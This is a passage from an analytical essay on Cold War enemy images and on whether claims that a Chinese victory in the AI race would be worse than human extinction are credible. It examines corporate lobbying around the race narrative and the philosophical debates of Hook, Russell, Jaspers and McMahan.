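Richter (1992), in *Perpetuating the Cold War*, argues that psychology alone can't explain why these beliefs lasted so long, and that domestic politics helped preserve them. Armies, ministries and secret police forces came to depend on the threat, and politicians used it to win support. Malenkov, Khrushchev and Kennedy all tried to change their country's picture of the enemy and failed, even in 1963, when the leaders of both countries tried at the same time. Hardliners on each side gave hardliners on the other plenty of evidence that friendliness could not be trusted. Until at least 1987, Richter writes, the burden of proof lay on those who questioned the hostile image.

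None of this shows that the hostile image was false. Jervis contrasted the spiral with deterrence theory, in which the rival does want to expand and concessions encourage it to demand more. The two theories lead to opposite advice, because reassurance can end a spiral but tempts an aggressor, while a threat may deter an aggressor but makes a spiral worse. Anyone choosing between them has to know what the rival wants, which is usually what people are arguing about. Frei also rejected the idea that the Cold War was just a misunderstanding. He thought a real conflict of interests produced the hostile images, which then made the conflict worse.

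### What people believed and what the archives showed

American opinion of the Soviet Union changed much more than Soviet rule did. Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* collects polls from the 1950s to the early 1980s. In 1954, 91 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of the Soviet Union. The figure fell to 30 percent in July 1973, when relations were good, and rose to 73 percent in January 1980, just after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

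The invasion was a good reason to think worse of Soviet foreign policy. It is less clear why opinion of communism as a form of government also worsened. The share who called it the worst kind rose from 44 percent in 1973 to 61 percent in 1982, though life in Soviet cities had hardly changed. Some people may have learned about the labour camps from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's books, or about the mass killings in Cambodia. But the premise concerns what it would be like to live under a rival's rule, and people's judgements of that probably also depended on how well the two governments were getting along.

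White's *Seeing Red* describes a 1983 survey that asked Americans what life was like in a communist country. Ninety-two percent said you heard only the news the government wanted you to hear, which was largely true of the Soviet Union. Eighty percent said you couldn't move without permission, and Soviet citizens did need a permit to live in the big cities. Seventy-five percent agreed that you couldn't pick or change your job. The state did assign new graduates to their first posts, but by then most Soviet workers could change jobs. Most of the answers described something real, and some exaggerated it.

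When the Soviet archives began to open in the 1990s, historians found that hawks had been right about several important matters. Stalin had approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and supplied weapons for it, which some Western writers had doubted. Secret police records listed about 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone. The Soviet Union had kept a huge biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such programmes, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. White found that in October 1947, 62 percent of Americans believed that American communists took orders from Moscow. He also describes how the leader of the American party asked Mikhail Gorbachev for money in 1987, after which KGB couriers delivered $2 million in cash.

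The historian John Lewis Gaddis concluded in *We Now Know* (1997) that a cold war was unavoidable as long as Stalin ruled the Soviet Union. His conclusion seriously challenges the view that the two sides simply misunderstood each other.

The archives also contained evidence against the hawks. In the autumn of 1979, according to Smith, 18 percent of Americans thought the Soviet Union sought global domination and would risk a major war to get it. By February 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, the figure was 39 percent. But Politburo records show that Soviet leaders had refused to send combat troops in March 1979, when the Afghan government asked for them. They changed their minds that December, partly because they feared the new Afghan leader would turn to the United States. The invasion was brutal, but it was not part of a plan to conquer the world.

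Soviet leaders also seem to have believed some of their own accusations. In the early 1980s, the KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, including changes at blood banks. Historians disagree about how frightened the leadership was. A 1964 Warsaw Pact plan, found in the Czech archives, can support either side. It has Czechoslovak troops reaching Lyon in about nine days, with the help of nuclear weapons, but it assumes that NATO has attacked first.

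The evidence that best supports the hawks concerns Soviet aggression, secrecy and cruelty. But the premise also depends on how long a victorious regime would last, and the evidence on that question is much worse for them. White cites a poll from June 1989 in which two thirds of Americans disagreed that communism was dying out. The Berlin Wall fell that November. A regime that had conquered the world might have lasted longer, because it would have had no free countries to compete with. Still, being right about Stalin's crimes did not show that people could predict how long such a system would survive.

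### The mirror-image fallacy

Conservatives used the phrase "mirror image" differently. Baroch (1982), in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a report for the Heritage Foundation, argued that Western officials kept misjudging the Soviet Union because they assumed it was like their own countries. These officials explained its behaviour by ordinary national interests and old Russian fears of invasion, and they looked for moderates and hardliners in the Kremlin like those in Washington. Baroch thought that Marxist-Leninist ideology drove Soviet policy instead, and that its goal was to replace free enterprise everywhere with communist rule. As evidence, he cited the 1977 Soviet constitution, which committed the state to supporting struggles for "national liberation and social progress" abroad.

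Bronfenbrenner and Frei found similarities in how the two sides saw each other, but the argument is correct that this doesn't make the two systems similar. The United States held competitive elections, while the Soviet Union had supported East Germany in building a wall to stop East Germans from leaving.

People on both sides also made the error that Baroch described, assuming that a rival is just like their own country. Frei noted that Soviet officials saw American demands for inspections as espionage, because in their own system outsiders had no right to see such information. American strategists assumed that their Soviet counterparts shared their distinction between "strategic" and "tactical" nuclear weapons. An analyst who makes this error may miss a real threat, or mistake a different way of thinking for one.

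But Baroch's method, like Dulles's, made it almost impossible to show that he was wrong about the Soviet Union. An American government agency had interviewed seventy Americans who regularly dealt with members of the Soviet elite. They reported that these Soviets saw their country's foreign policy as defensive, feared China, and admired American technology. Baroch dismissed this as Soviet disinformation. He called peaceful coexistence a tactical pause and described Soviet protests at President Reagan's accusations as feigned.

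Events soon tested some of Baroch's claims. He had approvingly quoted Solzhenitsyn's view that all Politburo members were united in seeking world conquest, and had written that Soviet strategy had never changed. Gorbachev, already a Politburo member when Baroch wrote, became Soviet leader less than three years later, and in 1989 he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. Baroch had also quoted the retired ambassador Charles Bohlen, who was pessimistic but allowed for such a change, seeing a thin hope that the Soviet Union would one day "act like a country instead of a cause".

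Even if Baroch had been right about Soviet aims, he would have shown only that the Soviet Union wanted to rule the world, not that its rule would be worse than extinction. The writers he relied on did not treat life under communism as worthless. Gerhart Niemeyer, a scholar at Notre Dame, called the Soviet system evil but summed up the situation as "moral man-immoral regime". Solzhenitsyn, who had survived the labour camps, wanted the West to unite with the oppressed peoples of the Soviet Union, including the Russians.

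## The public record: who gains from the premise in the AI race

Richter argued that during the Cold War, armies and politicians came to depend on the enemy they described. The convenience objection is that the same may be true of the race to build advanced AI. Anyone who believes that a Chinese victory would be worse than human extinction can justify almost any race. Many of the people who warn about a Chinese victory would gain from a race, through government contracts, investment or lighter regulation, so they have a reason to give these warnings even if the warnings are false. The popularity of the warnings among these people is therefore weak evidence that the warnings are true.

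The objection depends on two assumptions, that the people who spread the belief gain from it and that the belief they spread is the premise itself. Neither assumption implies that anyone is lying. The evidence for the first is much better than the evidence for the second.

### What companies said and what they got

In the paper *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and three colleagues traced how technology companies used the story of a race with China to promote policies they wanted. One of the four also wrote *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* for Transformer. That article, based largely on the paper, compares what executives said in hearings, advertisements and official submissions with what their companies wanted or received.

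American technology executives were warning about Chinese competition before ChatGPT. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

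Scale AI and Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract.

Other companies wanted fewer rules. In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, OpenAI sent the Trump administration suggestions for a national AI plan that mentioned China more than 30 times. OpenAI used China to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright limits on training data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology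 companies, describes the industry using the same argument against antitrust and privacy rules.

The argument seems to persuade policymakers. According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China. Politicians in both parties now speak this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". It also notes that Altman asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

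All this is good evidence that companies had an interest in the story and used it often. It is weaker evidence that the story caused the spending, because the Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about the Chinese military. It also doesn't show that the executives were insincere, since a person who fears China is more likely than most to start a defence company.

### Saying that China must not win

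Some of the strongest statements that Transformer quotes come from people with a clear interest in a race:

| Speaker | Claim | Interest in a race |
|---|---|---|
| Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | Defence contracts |
| Alex Karp, head of Palantir | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Defence contracts |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | Chinese dominance is the greatest single risk of AI | Investments in AI companies |
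| OpenAI | Democratic AI must prevail over Chinese authoritarian AI | Data centres, government customers, training data |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | The survival of the free world is at stake | A fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres |

No one claims in these statements that a Chinese victory would be worse than extinction. Andreessen comes closest to comparing the two, but he has dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone, so he has no need to weigh that outcome against Chinese rule. Wang took out a newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America had to win, and in the same year he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns officials against accepting a double-digit risk of losing control in order to win.

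Talk in Congress was often milder still. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, and most of the witnesses it discusses came from industry. One theme it identified was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. People can believe that without thinking Chinese rule would be especially terrible.

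The remark closest to the premise is about officials, not companies. Reporters from Axios wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's senior officials had calculated every risk to keep China from winning in AI, and had "basically said" that nothing else mattered. Taken literally, this implies the premise. But it is a paraphrase of private conversations, and something else evidently did matter to the administration, because it issued an order on AI safety that David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, said hobbled American companies.

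Companies have a reason to stop short of the premise. If a company said that extinction would be better than a Chinese victory, it would be admitting that its own product might cause extinction, and legislators would probably respond with more rules. Saying that China must not win brings the same benefits without the admission. In the race models discussed earlier, that weaker claim can also be enough to justify racing.

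The premise is therefore convenient mainly for people who already think that AI might kill everyone and want to build it anyway. This smaller group works in some laboratories and government offices, and lobbying records are little evidence of why its members believe what they do. The convenience objection is strong against the popular claim that America must win almost regardless of the consequences, but it is weaker against the premise, because few people have publicly asserted the premise in a way that can be traced to their interests.

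### Whether China is racing

In a chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh also compared what Westerners say about the race with how people in China describe AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote his conclusion that the story of a race for world dominance started out as "a fiction" and in important respects still is one. A race needs more than one participant, and he found that almost everyone promoting the strong version of the story was in the West. The real race to AGI, he wrote, was mostly between American companies. He had worried about such talk for years, and in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2017) looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

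Chinese policy documents support his conclusion. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which it would probably need to do to build AGI quickly. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke (2025) wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced that AGI was close.

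Rendall and colleagues reached a similar but more cautious judgement in October 2026. They wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least from its public statements and actions, and that neither country had imposed the secrecy and controls of the nuclear arms race. They also warned that China might feel compelled to race if Americans kept insisting that it was already racing.

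These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the chapter, the paper and the article in The Wire China, one of his co-authors wrote the Transformer article, and Rendall and colleagues quote his chapter. Still, other people can check these sources against the Chinese documents. A larger problem is that a government with a secret programme would publish the same documents. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a precedent. A crash programme in AI would be harder to hide because it needs enormous data centres. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the government could decide to back them.

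If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, America has less to gain by racing. Suppose the chance that China wins permanent control is 5 percent if America doesn't race. Racing can lower that chance by at most five percentage points, so if it raises the chance of extinction by ten points, defeat would have to be more than twice as bad as extinction to justify racing. But this evidence doesn't show how bad a Chinese victory would be. Someone who holds the premise can accept all the evidence and conclude only that America has more time.

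### Interests that point the other way

Some technology companies want to sell to China, so it is too simple to say that the industry frightens Washington for profit. Nvidia, which designs the most widely used AI chips, called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, among others, also resisted stronger controls. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and under that definition gaining Chinese customers is part of winning. According to Phenomenal World (2025), American technology executives had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and were looking for markets abroad.

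These chip sellers fit the general idea that people believe what suits them, since their view of China is as convenient for them as a defence contractor's is. But they push for the opposite policies. The industry's interests therefore don't prove that it exaggerates the threat, because part of the industry benefits from playing it down.

Washington hasn't behaved as if it held the premise either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought a Chinese victory would be worse than extinction would be unlikely to sell China the means to achieve it, unless it thought the sales would keep China dependent on American chips. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker said that rivalry brings out the best in the American economy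 and politics, but also doubted that it motivated most American policy.

Some hawks have no obvious financial interest. Jason Matheny, who had researched risks to human survival at Oxford, was one of several officials behind the Biden administration's chip controls, which cost American companies sales. Transformer's reporting mentions no profit he stood to make. He and his colleagues may have gained influence, as anyone does when a government takes their advice.

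Critics of the race have interests too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage. Its author spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. Amadori and colleagues work for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and for the AI company Conjecture. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research centres that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden administration's fear of losing the race. Transformer's article is somewhat more credible because it criticises work that its own funder supported.

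### How a policy can produce the belief

People who gain nothing from a race may still have a motive to believe the worst of a rival. McMahan thought that people may need to hate those they threaten with annihilation to ease their own conscience. Planning the deaths of millions of ordinary people is hard, but it is easier if one thinks of them as evil. On this account, a country first threatens its rival and then comes to believe what would make the threat acceptable.

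Laboratory evidence suggests that this can happen on a small scale. In 1960, the psychologists Keith Davis and Edward Jones had students read a harsh judgement to another student. Those who had felt free to refuse and expected no chance to take their words back came to like that student less.

McMahan's own example, President Reagan's "evil empire" speech, is less convincing, because Reagan had been a fierce anti-communist since the 1940s, long before he commanded any missiles. McMahan also thought such attitudes could not relax much while deterrence lasted. But in 1988, when both countries still had thousands of warheads, Reagan said in Red Square that his "evil empire" remark had been about another time.

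Someone who builds an AI system that he thinks has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is in a similar position to the people McMahan described. He is endangering billions of people who have done nothing to him, and believing that they would otherwise suffer something worse than death would ease his conscience. If he accepts a greater risk, the alternative has to be worse to justify it. If his estimate of the danger from AI rises over the years, and he also describes Chinese rule as worse without any new information about China, then he probably holds that belief because it justifies the policy. Researchers could look for this pattern in the dated speeches and essays of executives and officials.

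### When a belief's origin counts against it

Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. A dream is poor evidence about chemistry, but chemists confirmed the structure by other means. Similarly, a weapons manufacturer could be right that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction.

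Yet the origin of a belief sometimes matters. If a man learns that he thinks his neighbour is a thief only because a hypnotist told him so, he should drop the belief until he finds evidence. Such arguments are called debunking arguments. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, by the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), breaks them into two premises. The first is that a certain process explains why someone holds the belief, and the second is that this process does not track the truth. If both are correct, the belief is unjustified, though it may happen to be true. A useful test is whether the believer would hold the belief even if it were false.

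The test applies to people's judgement, not to evidence they provide. A mother might believe her son innocent of a burglary whatever he had done, so a court learns little from her confidence. But if she has a dated photograph of him at a wedding that night, the court should look at it. Likewise, if Palantir's executives produced reliable evidence about Chinese plans, their contracts wouldn't be a reason to ignore it.

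An example with illustrative probabilities makes the difference clearer. Suppose a listener is 20 percent confident that a Chinese victory would be worse than extinction, and then hears one person assert it.

| Person asserting it | Chance of asserting it if true | Chance of asserting it if false | Listener's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who would gain from a race | 95% | 90% | 21% |
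| Analyst with no stake | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Executive who would lose from a race | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The first executive's statement barely changes the listener's estimate, because he would probably make it whether or not it was true. But it doesn't lower the estimate below 20 percent, and a critic who treats his motive as evidence that the claim is false commits the genetic fallacy. A hundred executives with the same motive add little more evidence than one, since that motive explains why they all agree.

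Money can distort a debate even when every argument is honest. If one side pays for a hundred papers and the other for ten, a reader who judges each paper on its merits will still find more good arguments for the first side. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". Nobody has spent a comparable sum on working out what life would be like if China won.

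### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis, a British doctor, described a related warning sign in *Beware Surprising and Suspicious Convergence* (2016). In his example, a man argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts. When his friend says she cares more about human welfare, he replies that giving to the opera is the best way to improve that too. Opera may improve welfare somewhat, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the same donation were best by two such different standards. More likely, he wants to give to the opera and is looking for reasons.

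OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration is open to the same suspicion, because the company argued that every policy it wanted was necessary for beating China. This may be innocent, since a country that needs strong AI will often benefit from helping its AI companies. But the premise would extend the coincidence much further, because the race that is best for OpenAI would also be best for America and for a farmer in Brazil who might die because of it.

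One test of sincerity is whether people also support policies that would hurt their own interests. Anyone who dreads a Chinese victory above all else should welcome tight security, strict chip controls and perhaps even government ownership of AI companies. Meta funded a group that ran advertisements about the race with China, while Meta's trade association resisted stronger chip controls. That looks bad, although someone could sincerely think the controls backfire by encouraging China to make its own chips. Anthropic has called for tighter controls, but this requires little sacrifice because it sells no chips and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors.

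Critics should apply the same check to themselves. The conclusion that China isn't racing is also convenient for someone who has always wanted stricter regulation, lower military spending and better relations with China.

### What a convenient belief should cost

Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying over AI with earlier cases in which groups with special access to information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The American "missile gap" shows how a government can deal with this. In the late 1950s, the Air Force wanted more missiles, and its intelligence branch gave much higher estimates of the Soviet missile force than the Army and Navy did. The government gathered better evidence, rather than believing the Air Force because it had the most expertise or ignoring it because it had the most to gain. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped the government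 cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

A convenient belief should face stricter checks than an inconvenient one, but nobody should reject it just because it is convenient. Satellite photographs can't show how a rival would govern after winning, so claims about that need other checks. Companies that would gain from a race could supply evidence, but people with no stake in the result should weigh it, much as Vitoria wanted princes to consult advisers who were free of greed. Those people should estimate how cruel a rival's rule would be separately from how long it would last, because they can compare the cruelty with how the rival treats people now, while the length is mostly guesswork. They should also write down in advance what evidence would make them lower each estimate.

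Even a small correction could change the decision. In the earlier example, a government unsure whether its picture of the rival was accurate could justify a race only if it was at least 62 percent confident in that picture. Suppose it was 70 percent confident, partly because of warnings from companies that would have given them whatever the rival was like, and its confidence fell to 60 percent once it stopped counting them. It would have learned nothing good about the rival and could still justify spending heavily on defence, but it could no longer justify the race.

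## The case for the premise, and the answers to it

Evidence about lobbying and bias can't settle whether a rival's victory would be worse than extinction, so the arguments for that claim have to be judged on their merits. Defenders argue that the two sides differ, that the effects of a rival's victory might be permanent, and that some futures contain more suffering than good. Critics can accept much of this and still deny that these points make extinction the lesser evil.

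### Hook and Russell

In 1958, the American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist, debated nuclear weapons with Bertrand Russell in the magazine *The New Leader*. Russell was campaigning for nuclear disarmament. Christianity Today (1958) quotes a *Time* report that he expected disarmament to bring Communist domination and thought this preferable to the prospect of nuclear war. Hook (1962) restated his case in *The Cold War and the West*, a symposium to which Arendt also contributed.

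Hook acknowledged that the West still contained many injustices, but he wrote that people who could freely give or refuse their consent could remove them with enough courage and persistence, while people under a communist dictatorship could not. He compared Britain's treatment of Russell with the Soviet treatment of the novelist Boris Pasternak. Britain had given Russell, its severest critic, the Order of Merit, and had dealt gently with him even when he urged people to break the law. The Soviet authorities had humiliated Pasternak, and not one Soviet writer had defended him in public.

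The symmetry objection concerns only sincerity, so it leaves room for a difference of this kind. Hook granted that his opponents were sincere. He wrote that Communists were "not devils but fellow mortals" who believed that history had chosen them to save everyone on earth, however many people they killed in the process. Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* remarked that the Russians also claimed the heritage of Greece and Rome and promised freedom once they had defeated capitalism. Hook would answer that only one side had kept the means of discovering its own mistakes.

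He was right about that difference, but it shows only that a Western victory would be better than a Soviet one, not that a Soviet victory would be worse than extinction. A hospital that investigates its mistakes is better than one that hides them, but a town may still be better off with the worse hospital than with none.

Hook himself claimed no more than this. He called the choice between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd". He thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a war would destroy all life, and he was convinced that no nuclear war would happen if the West was prepared to fight one. He also thought disarmament might not bring safety, since a nuclear-armed China could fall out with the Kremlin and leave the West "both Red and Dead". His quarrel with Russell was therefore mostly about probabilities. *On Absolute Morality*, another argument against unilateral disarmament,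 conceded that if the choice were really between surrender and death for the whole human race, choosing death would take "a curious morality indeed".

Hook thought the Soviet camps were hardly better than the Nazi ones for the millions who died there. His hardest question was why, if fear of a nuclear holocaust justified surrender to Moscow, anyone had expected people to die fighting Hitler to resist evils that others now found tolerable.

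Kenny later gave part of the answer. Hitler's armies, police and gaolers caused most of the deaths in that war, so its death toll can't justify the West killing as many people in the next one. Hitler also had no nuclear weapons. A just war requires some hope of victory, and Kenny thought that even a carefully limited attack would be reckless against an enemy willing to retaliate massively. The soldiers who fought Hitler also expected other people to survive and live in freedom.

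*The Manhattan Trap* quotes Compton's remark that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", and calls this an extreme position. But Compton reportedly set the three-in-a-million limit for the first atomic test, which suggests that he didn't insist on zero risk.

*Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) describes an article of October 1945 in which Russell himself said he would prefer "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. He wanted a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would be forced to join, by war if necessary. His position falls slightly short of the premise, because the bombs of 1945 could not have wiped out humanity. By the time hydrogen bombs had made extinction conceivable, he was campaigning against nuclear war.

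Someone can be right about how evil a rival is and still choose a gamble that helps it win. Lackey also explains how badly Russell's war might have gone. The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945 and no more than fifty in 1948. In a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio, that year, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. Lackey concludes that an attack would have massacred innocent Russians and ended with the Soviet army occupying continental Western Europe, the outcome Russell wanted to prevent.

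Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, answered people on either side who said they would prefer human extinction to the other side's victory. He argued that even if communism were as bad as its worst enemies say, or anti-communism as bad as the most extreme Stalinists say, later generations could improve the society that resulted, just as people had in time reformed or swept away dreadful tyrannies in the past. After extinction, nobody could build a good society "upon a world of corpses".

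Russell also doubted the West's sincerity, because it befriended the dictatorships in Spain and Portugal while Portugal was brutally suppressing the people of Angola. Hook could have replied that voters in free countries can change such policies. Both dictatorships ended in the 1970s, which is at least as good evidence for Russell's claim that tyrannies eventually end as for Hook's confidence in the West.

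### Freedom and a life worth living

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers went further than Hook. The Nazis had forced him out of his university post, and his wife was Jewish. In a 1958 book translated as *The Future of Mankind*, he described two ultimate dangers, the atomic bomb, which could end human life, and totalitarian rule, which could end the kind of life worth living. He thought people could risk even humanity's existence to save a life of freedom.

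If Jaspers was right that a totalitarian conqueror would destroy everything that makes survival valuable, conquest would be about as bad as extinction, not worse. The premise also requires that life under such a regime be worse than no life at all.

Arendt had been Jaspers's student, and in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) she had described the Nazi and Soviet camps as attempts to change human nature. Yet she rejected the idea she found behind "better dead than Red", that people who lose their freedom lose their human nature with it. She traced the slogan to the ancient conviction that slaves are not human, and she didn't think anyone still believed this, least of all the liberals who used the slogan. Her distinction between choosing death for oneself and choosing it for the human race was already familiar by February 1958, when the Worldview editorial *To the Summit—Reluctantly* cited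 it.

Kenny's question about whether the Poles wanted the West to bomb Warsaw tests Jaspers's view against the experience of people who had lost much of their freedom. Under martial law, Poles went to church, brought up children and printed illegal newspapers, and most of them evidently thought their lives worth living. A defender of Jaspers can fairly reply that Poland in 1982 was not what he meant by totalitarian rule, and that a labour camp would be a better comparison. But even under Stalin, most Soviet citizens were outside the camps, so the defender would have to explain why a world regime would treat most people worse.

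Kenny added that a country which fought a one-sided nuclear war would itself destroy any claim to humane values worth dying for. This is awkward for Jaspers, because a government that risks everyone's lives for human dignity treats most of those people as stakes in a bet they never agreed to.

### McMahan's argument

McMahan's question about what the slogan means was a preliminary to a longer argument against nuclear deterrence. In outline, McMahan reasoned as follows:

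1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for people in the West, for people everywhere else, and where future generations are concerned.
2. So it is considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it carries a significant risk of nuclear war within about thirty years.
4. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on other defences, nuclear war would become less likely. Soviet domination would become more likely, but not by significantly more.
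5. Any other bad effects of the change would not outweigh this benefit.
6. It is better to reduce the chance of a very bad outcome, even at the cost of raising the chance of a significantly less bad one, if the increase is not significantly greater than the reduction.
7. So giving up nuclear weapons would be better than continuing with deterrence as it stood.

He didn't conclude that disarmament was the best policy of all. An arsenal just large enough to deter a nuclear attack might have been better than either.

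Much of the argument depends on what a war would do to people then alive. McMahan expected it to kill most people in the West, and he thought most of them would have found life under Soviet rule worth living. The survivors would not have kept their freedom, since any government after the war would have had to be authoritarian. Russell had made a similar point by citing Herman Kahn, a strategist who defended nuclear war in some circumstances but expected even the best outcome to be "disaster socialism". For many people in poor countries, McMahan thought, Soviet domination might have been no worse than the life they already had. He asked whether it was better to be a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States supported.

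The point about survivors doesn't apply to an AI race. A large nuclear war would destroy freedom in the countries that fought it, but a government racing to build advanced AI hopes to win without a catastrophe and keep its country free. Racing is therefore more like deterrence, which risks a disaster, than like fighting a nuclear war.

Another argument for the premise is that extinction can't harm future generations, because they would never exist, while Soviet rule would harm them a great deal. A father might then conclude that he should spare his descendants from tyranny even at the risk of having none. McMahan answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviet Union conquered the world, different couples would meet, and even the same couples would conceive at different times. Eventually, no one alive would have existed without the conquest. If their lives were worth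 living, the conquest would not have made them worse off.

So the reason to spare future people from Soviet rule must be impersonal, rather than a concern about harm to them as individuals. It might be, for instance, that the world is better if the people in it are free. But McMahan argued that, from this impersonal standpoint, it matters more that people with worthwhile lives exist at all.

His argument that their existence matters starts from a claim almost everyone accepts: it is wrong to create a person whose life will be so miserable that it is worse than no life. The natural explanation is that this harms the person. If creating someone can harm them, then creating someone with a good life can benefit them, and we have some reason to benefit people.

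Many philosophers resist this conclusion, often because there is nobody to complain if a happy person never exists. McMahan replied with the case of a policy that slightly benefits people now but lowers the quality of life for everyone in the distant future. Adopting the policy seems clearly wrong, even though those later people could not complain that it had made them worse off, because it would also change who is born.

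A strange consequence of his argument is that, if the loss of good lives were all that mattered, failing to settle a second planet could be as bad as letting humanity die out on this one, since as many good lives might never be lived. McMahan answered that extinction would also end human culture and take away much of the meaning of living people's projects, whereas leaving a planet empty would do neither.

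When comparing the two futures, he assumed that lives under Soviet rule would be worth living, and he added that such rule "could not be expected to last forever". Defenders of the premise can dispute both points.

### Whether a victory could be permanent

Long before anyone worried about AI, Hook argued that a worldwide Soviet victory could be permanent. Resistance movements under Hitler had drawn support from countries that were still free. If the Soviet Union ruled everywhere and had the only nuclear weapons, it could order any community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed. The community would probably obey, for the same reasons that had led people to disarm.

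Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the modern version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that past dictatorships were never permanent, but that superintelligence could remove nearly every historical threat to a dictator's rule. AI systems could monitor all citizens for dissent and question them with near-perfect lie detectors. Robots that always obey could replace soldiers and police, so the ruler would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. Aschenbrenner values democracy partly because he is unsure which values are right, and a permanent dictatorship would prevent anyone from correcting its mistakes.

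He doesn't go as far as the premise, because he never says whether losing the race or extinction would be worse. He writes that "we risk it all" if America and its allies lose, but he also says that he doesn't know what Chinese leaders intend and that they might behave responsibly. He fears self-destruction as well as defeat, and he wants a long lead partly so that the United States could slow down for safety without falling behind, perhaps by six months at a critical moment.

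Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also called for democracies to lead. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his hope that they will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, so the second phrase describes a permanent victory for one side, though neither phrase implies that extinction would be better than defeat. Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry about their security. An official in Beijing could cite it as evidence that Americans want the same kind of lock-in that Americans fear from China.

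Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a state that considers defeat as bad as extinction. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. Because it considers these outcomes equally bad, it accepts a 10 percent risk of losing control to avoid a 20 percent risk of either outcome. This ranking reflects a national perspective, and Katzke and Futerman say that from humanity's perspective, human survival matters more than American security.

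People who doubt that a rival's rule would be permanent usually point out that earlier forecasts of permanence, such as Kirkpatrick's about the Soviet Union, proved wrong. But a regime with advanced AI might lack the weaknesses that brought the Soviet Union down.

Tyrannies, as Russell said, end when people sweep them away or reform them, and AI would affect the two differently. Obedient machines would make a regime much harder to sweep away. The Soviet hardliners' coup of August 1991 failed partly because soldiers were unwilling to attack the crowd around the Russian parliament, whereas robots would have attacked it.

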